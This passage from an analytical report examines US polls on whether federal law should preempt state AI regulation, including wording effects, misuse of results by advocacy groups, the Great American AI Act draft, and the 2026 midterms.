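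Republicans preferred the ceiling by 46 percent to 38, but they had just answered three questions that presented preemption as their party's position. One question later, they favored letting states add rules to a federal standard by 44 to 40. Tavern had reversed the order of the options and called the federal standard a "minimum" in the pro-state answer, which may have made the standard seem weaker. Perhaps 520 to 540 Republicans remained in the survey by then, which gives the lead a margin of error of about 8 points before weighting, and neither result shows a firm preference.

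Another problem with the later questions is that the number of respondents fell from 2,257 to 1,468 by the end, with no explanation in the toplines. If people quit partway through, those who stayed may have cared more about AI or politics, and weighting by age or education would not necessarily correct for that.

### The less one-sided YouGov result

YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) asked 14,928 adults on November 26 whether they would support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. The results were 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30 percent. When YouGov (2026) repeated the question word for word the following spring, the answers ran from "strongly support" through "strongly oppose" to "not sure." If the November results are in the same order, 34 percent supported blocking state laws, 36 percent opposed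 it and 30 percent were unsure.

A tie is a fair description of this two-point lead. The lead is larger than its margin of error, which is about 1.3 points before weighting with almost 15,000 respondents, but it is calculated from four rounded figures, and rounding alone could produce all of it.

This is the most awkward result for opponents of preemption, because YouGov had found them ahead by 38 points in its poll for the Institute for Family Studies. YouGov surveyed all adults here but voters for the institute, which may account for some of the difference. However, the share who were unsure was only six points higher among adults, while support was 15 points higher. Mentioning a military spending bill may have made preemption sound underhanded in the institute's question, but its June question didn't mention one and produced nearly the same result. Some adults may also have read "the federal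 government" and "regulating AI" quickly and thought the proposal was for federal regulation. None of these explanations is fully convincing. At the least, the 3-to-1 ratio that the institute publicized depends on how the question is worded and who is surveyed.

A Democratic firm and a Republican firm interviewed 1,001 registered voters for Fox News, which also had no bill to promote, on December 12–15, just after Trump signed the order. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, which left the states and Congress effectively tied (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The worry about China that TechNet repeatedly measured therefore did not lead most voters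 to want faster progress.

TechNet had asked a similar question without offering the states as an option. Forty-nine percent of its respondents wanted Congress to decide on AI laws, 17 percent wanted the president to, and 14 percent wanted someone else to. In both polls, few people wanted the president in charge, which suggested that an executive order might be unpopular.

Only one of these polls asked about the order directly. Morning Consult, the firm that TechNet had used a month earlier, surveyed 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project on December 17–19. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) first told voters that Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. Fifty-seven percent then said states should be able to pass such laws to address local needs, and 24 percent said states should be prohibited from doing so to spare companies a patchwork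 of laws. The question included an argument for each side, which makes it fairer than most. But its introduction overstated what the order did and named Trump, and the preceding question asked whether his dinner for technology executives gave them undue influence. The toplines aren't broken down by party, so they can't show whether Republicans rallied to him.

### How campaigners used the polls

TechNet used its poll to urge Congress to act. TechNet (2025) quoted its chief executive, Linda Moore, saying that Americans "continue to want a single national policy." It wrote in the headline of its announcement that they preferred "Congress — Not Individual States or Other Entities" to lead on AI, although the poll question did not offer the states as an option. TechNet also reported that 68 percent thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. But voters had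 agreed with a statement about "national security standards," which would not include, for example, a state's rules on the security of AI systems used in its hospitals.

Demand Progress aimed its press release, *Poll* (2025), at Democratic leaders. It published the release on December 5, four days after the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position by saying the issue had not reached the leadership yet. The group warned that 57 percent of Democrats would think less of Jeffries and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, if they supported preemption. It left out the results on state laws (52–35) and on the choice between a floor and a ceiling, arguably the poll's two most informative findings.

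The release also said that 79 percent of "Independent voters" wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption. According to the toplines, Tavern asked that question only of people who identified as Democrats. Some of them still appear in a column for independents, presumably because Tavern sorted respondents for its tables by a second measure, such as party registration. Judging by how the columns average out, there were around 90 of them. On the question Tavern asked everyone, independents favored state laws by 54 percent to 34, a solid lead but much smaller than 79 to 4. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, repeated the claim that independents wanted Democrats in Congress to fight preemption.

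Members of Congress now cited polls too, though not always polls about blocking state laws. In a November 26 letter to the leaders of both chambers, Matsui (2025) and dozens of other House Democrats called preemption "unpopular" and wrote that the American people rejected it. Their evidence was Gallup's September finding on AI safety rules, which was not about state laws. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a compilation by a consumer advocacy group opposed to preemption, summarizes more than a dozen polls, but only the Echelon poll from May asked about blocking state laws.

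The Institute for Family Studies used its poll results to make its case to Republicans. Michael Toscano, who runs its technology program, cited the 43–25 result among Trump voters in American Thinker's *Deciding our AI Future* and wrote that Republican leaders were "deeply disconnected from Republican voters." He claimed that the institute had polled preemption three times and found overwhelming bipartisan opposition each time. According to the institute, however, the September poll asked whether Congress should put children's safety with chatbots ahead of helping the AI industry, and mentioned preemption only as an example of such help.

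Toscano did not reject national rules, however. The article said both sides ultimately wanted a federal standard and that opponents of preemption would give up some state powers in return for stronger federal regulation, if Congress debated it openly.

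## 2026: polls on preemption paired with federal rules, and the midterm elections

In 2026 supporters of preemption began offering federal rules in return for it. A voter who rejects a bare ban on state laws might accept one that comes with a national standard, so the 2025 polls became a weaker guide to opinion on what Congress was considering. The most useful new evidence came from a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger AI regulation. It found that half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, although AI seems to have decided few races.

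### The Great American AI Act

In March, the White House released a national AI policy framework that focused on preempting state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more representatives from each party backed it. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, repeated the warning about a patchwork of fifty state laws but added that states would keep the ability to protect children (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

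The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years instead of ten, and would not preempt laws on how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office said it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office said California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models would be "federalized," though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

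In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to explain how they secure their models and respond to safety incidents. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year.

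The draft would set federal rules for model development and bar states from going further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little in exchange for preemption, because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, despite its three Democratic backers.

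On July 23, part of the broader draft became a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes as a stand-alone measure in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors. Congress had not passed it by the midterms.

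### Polls in the sponsors' districts

Before the draft came out, the Tech Oversight Project hired Public Policy Polling to survey likely voters in both sponsors' districts. The firm polled 866 voters in Obernolte's district on May 14–15 and 637 in Trahan's on May 19–20. The percentages below come from the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

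| Response, as the sponsor summarized it | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Opposed weakening the state's chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening them | 53% | 66% |

The announcement paraphrases the questions, and the word "weaken" presupposes an answer to the point in dispute, since Trahan's office argued that national standards would do the job better than state ones. The polls tested what states would lose, but none of the published results concerns the audits, fines or other federal duties that the draft would add. Voters could not have known the details because the text was not released until at least two weeks later. The announcement also omits how many people supported the changes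 or were unsure, so the size of the lead is unknown.

The chatbot results are even harder to apply to the draft, which exempted laws on the use of AI. The Tech Oversight Project argued that companies would get around the exemption by claiming that chatbot laws regulate model development. They might, but the group described the bill as covering any law that "relates to" development, which is broader than the draft's wording, "specifically regulating." Voters who opposed weakening chatbot laws were opposing something the sponsors said their bill would not do.

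Even so, the results from Obernolte's district are awkward for supporters of preemption. Voters there had elected a Republican, but most of them opposed relaxing California's rules on catastrophic risk. The 7-point gap between the districts on that question is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 5 points.

The Tech Oversight Project tailored its criticism to each district. In *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), its director, Sacha Haworth, accused Obernolte of "going full Washington." Ten days later, in *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), Haworth told a Democratic audience that Trahan was negotiating a "MAGA-blessed AI deal." The Massachusetts poll also used a party cue, with 51 percent reporting serious concerns about Trahan backing policies supported by technology executives who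 fund Trump's ballroom and campaign.

### What voters would accept once Congress acts

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about state laws without naming a party or a bill. It surveyed 2,830 likely voters on January 17–21 (*Generic Toplines*, 2026) and 1,007 on June 10–11 (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026), a week after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
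|---|---|---|---|---|
| *January, first question* | | | | |
| States should be allowed to set their own AI rules | 52% | 60% | 45% | 52% |
| States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 33% | 29% | 41% | 28% |
| *January, second question* | | | | |
| States should be allowed to, even if the federal government also regulates AI | 49% | 57% | 42% | 47% |
| Only the federal government should regulate AI, and its law should override state laws | 37% | 32% | 45% | 35% |
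| *June* | | | | |
| States should be allowed to until Congress passes federal legislation | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States should be allowed to set their own AI rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |

The first January result is almost identical to the one Tavern Research got for Demand Progress in November, both overall and among Republicans. Tavern had first asked whether people trusted AI companies, while AIPI had first asked about export controls, cybersecurity and keeping AI away from America's enemies, which might more readily make people think of the federal government. The similar results suggest that neither set of lead-in questions changed the answers much.

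Republicans were about evenly divided on both January questions. The sample included roughly 960 Republicans, so the margin of error on their leads is nearly 8 points after weighting. In Tavern's poll, Republicans preferred a federal ceiling to a floor by 8 points after hearing that their party wanted preemption. In the January question, which did not mention the parties' positions, they preferred the ceiling by 3. A smaller lead is what one would expect if the party labels had mattered, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

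When the June poll added another option, only 16 percent said states should not be able to regulate AI at all, about half the share in January. Among Republicans, the share fell from 41 percent to 20. The two polls sampled different people, so they can't show that individuals changed their minds. But it seems likely that many people who say states shouldn't regulate AI mean that Congress should do it, and would tolerate state laws in the meantime. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws before Congress had set its own rules.

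The June results were also favorable to Obernolte and Trahan. About two-thirds of respondents accepted, at least in principle, that states might have to stop when Congress acts, counting the 50 percent who chose the temporary option and the 16 percent who would bar state rules outright. Only a fifth chose state rules with no end date. Support for the temporary option differed by only 10 points between Trump voters (46 percent) and Harris voters (56 percent).

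That reading may overstate support for preemption, though. "Until Congress passes federal legislation" does not specify what the legislation would contain or whether it would displace stricter state laws. When AIPI spelled out the choice in January, 49 percent wanted states to keep regulating alongside the federal government. People can also choose a middle option simply because it sounds moderate. Elsewhere in the June poll, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but just 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The same respondents' support for a ban depended on the alternative offered, and their answers to the questions about states could too.

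Federal rules were far more popular than preemption. In June, AIPI found that 71 percent of voters supported a bill requiring companies to test the most powerful AI systems for safety before release, while 13 percent opposed it. The question gave an argument for each side, and support was 72 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. Trump had just ordered voluntary reviews of new models, but voters preferred required reviews by 65 percent to 22. AIPI asked these questions among many others about AI's dangers, which probably raised support somewhat. It did not ask whether voters would give up state laws to get the tests, the trade Congress would have to make.

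### Trump's voters and the China argument

Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to want the federal government to set AI rules in a May poll, according to POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*. Trump voters preferred federal to state rules by 59 percent to 24, and Harris voters did by 51 percent to 27. The poll supports TechNet's finding that most people in both parties prefer national rules, and it comes from a news organization with no stake in the result. The majorities are smaller than TechNet's, partly because about a fifth of POLITICO's respondents chose neither level of government.

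About three in four Trump voters thought the government should either impose strict regulations on AI or set broad principles for companies to work out, while 13 percent thought it should stay out. They were divided over competition with China, the argument that supporters of preemption had used most. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54 percent put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed the technology faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing that option and 42 percent preferring to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer safeguards.

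Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a May Fox News poll in which 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64 percent of likely voters wanted government regulation and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. Neither result measures support for preemption.

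### The midterms as a test

Elections are a harder test than polls that ask whether a position would make people "less likely" to support a candidate, because respondents give up nothing by answering. On November 3, Democrats took both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to an article published the next day, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for* (Franzen, 2026). They also flipped more than 40 House seats, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spent money on AI politics.

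Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million. Those favoring stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and the industry side spent $27.9 million, mostly through the Leading the Future network, which wants one federal law to preempt state laws. The network's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including a South Carolina Senate race in which the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline." Candidates backed by the committees favoring stricter rules did better overall.

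Most of that difference probably comes from party. The Public First network, which Anthropic helped fund, backed candidates from both parties who were meant to support AI safety. Gage names four Democrats, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, the network's Republicans should have done better. In one Florida House race, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat with industry backing, beat a Republican with AI safety backing.

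Two other groups, which campaigned against the industry's political influence, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The groups' separate counts add up to 11 because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The national swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is little evidence of the groups' effect.

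In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Shakeel Hashim (2026), editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He still expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage seems to support that view, with 56 percent of voters calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can call several issues major factors and still choose their usual party. The question also combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills.

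Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those results suggest that overriding local decisions about data centers would be politically risky, but they are little evidence of who voters think should write the rules for AI models. No contest put preemption itself to a vote, and it is hard to find one that the issue decided.

### Preemption before the new Congress

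The election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which changes who will negotiate over preemption but leaves the issue largely unsettled. POLITICO reported in May that many Democrats preferred to wait for the midterms before advancing AI legislation because they considered the proposed safeguards weaker than those the states already had. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under Democratic leaders.

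Hashim predicts that within a few months Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, more cautiously expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Both predictions could come true if Congress sets rules for model developers and leaves the states to regulate how people use AI.

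Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate, but overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an opening for lighter rules. The veto also lets Trump demand preemption, the center of the White House's March framework, in exchange for signing mandatory safety standards. Democrats would then have to decide how many state laws to give up for those standards.
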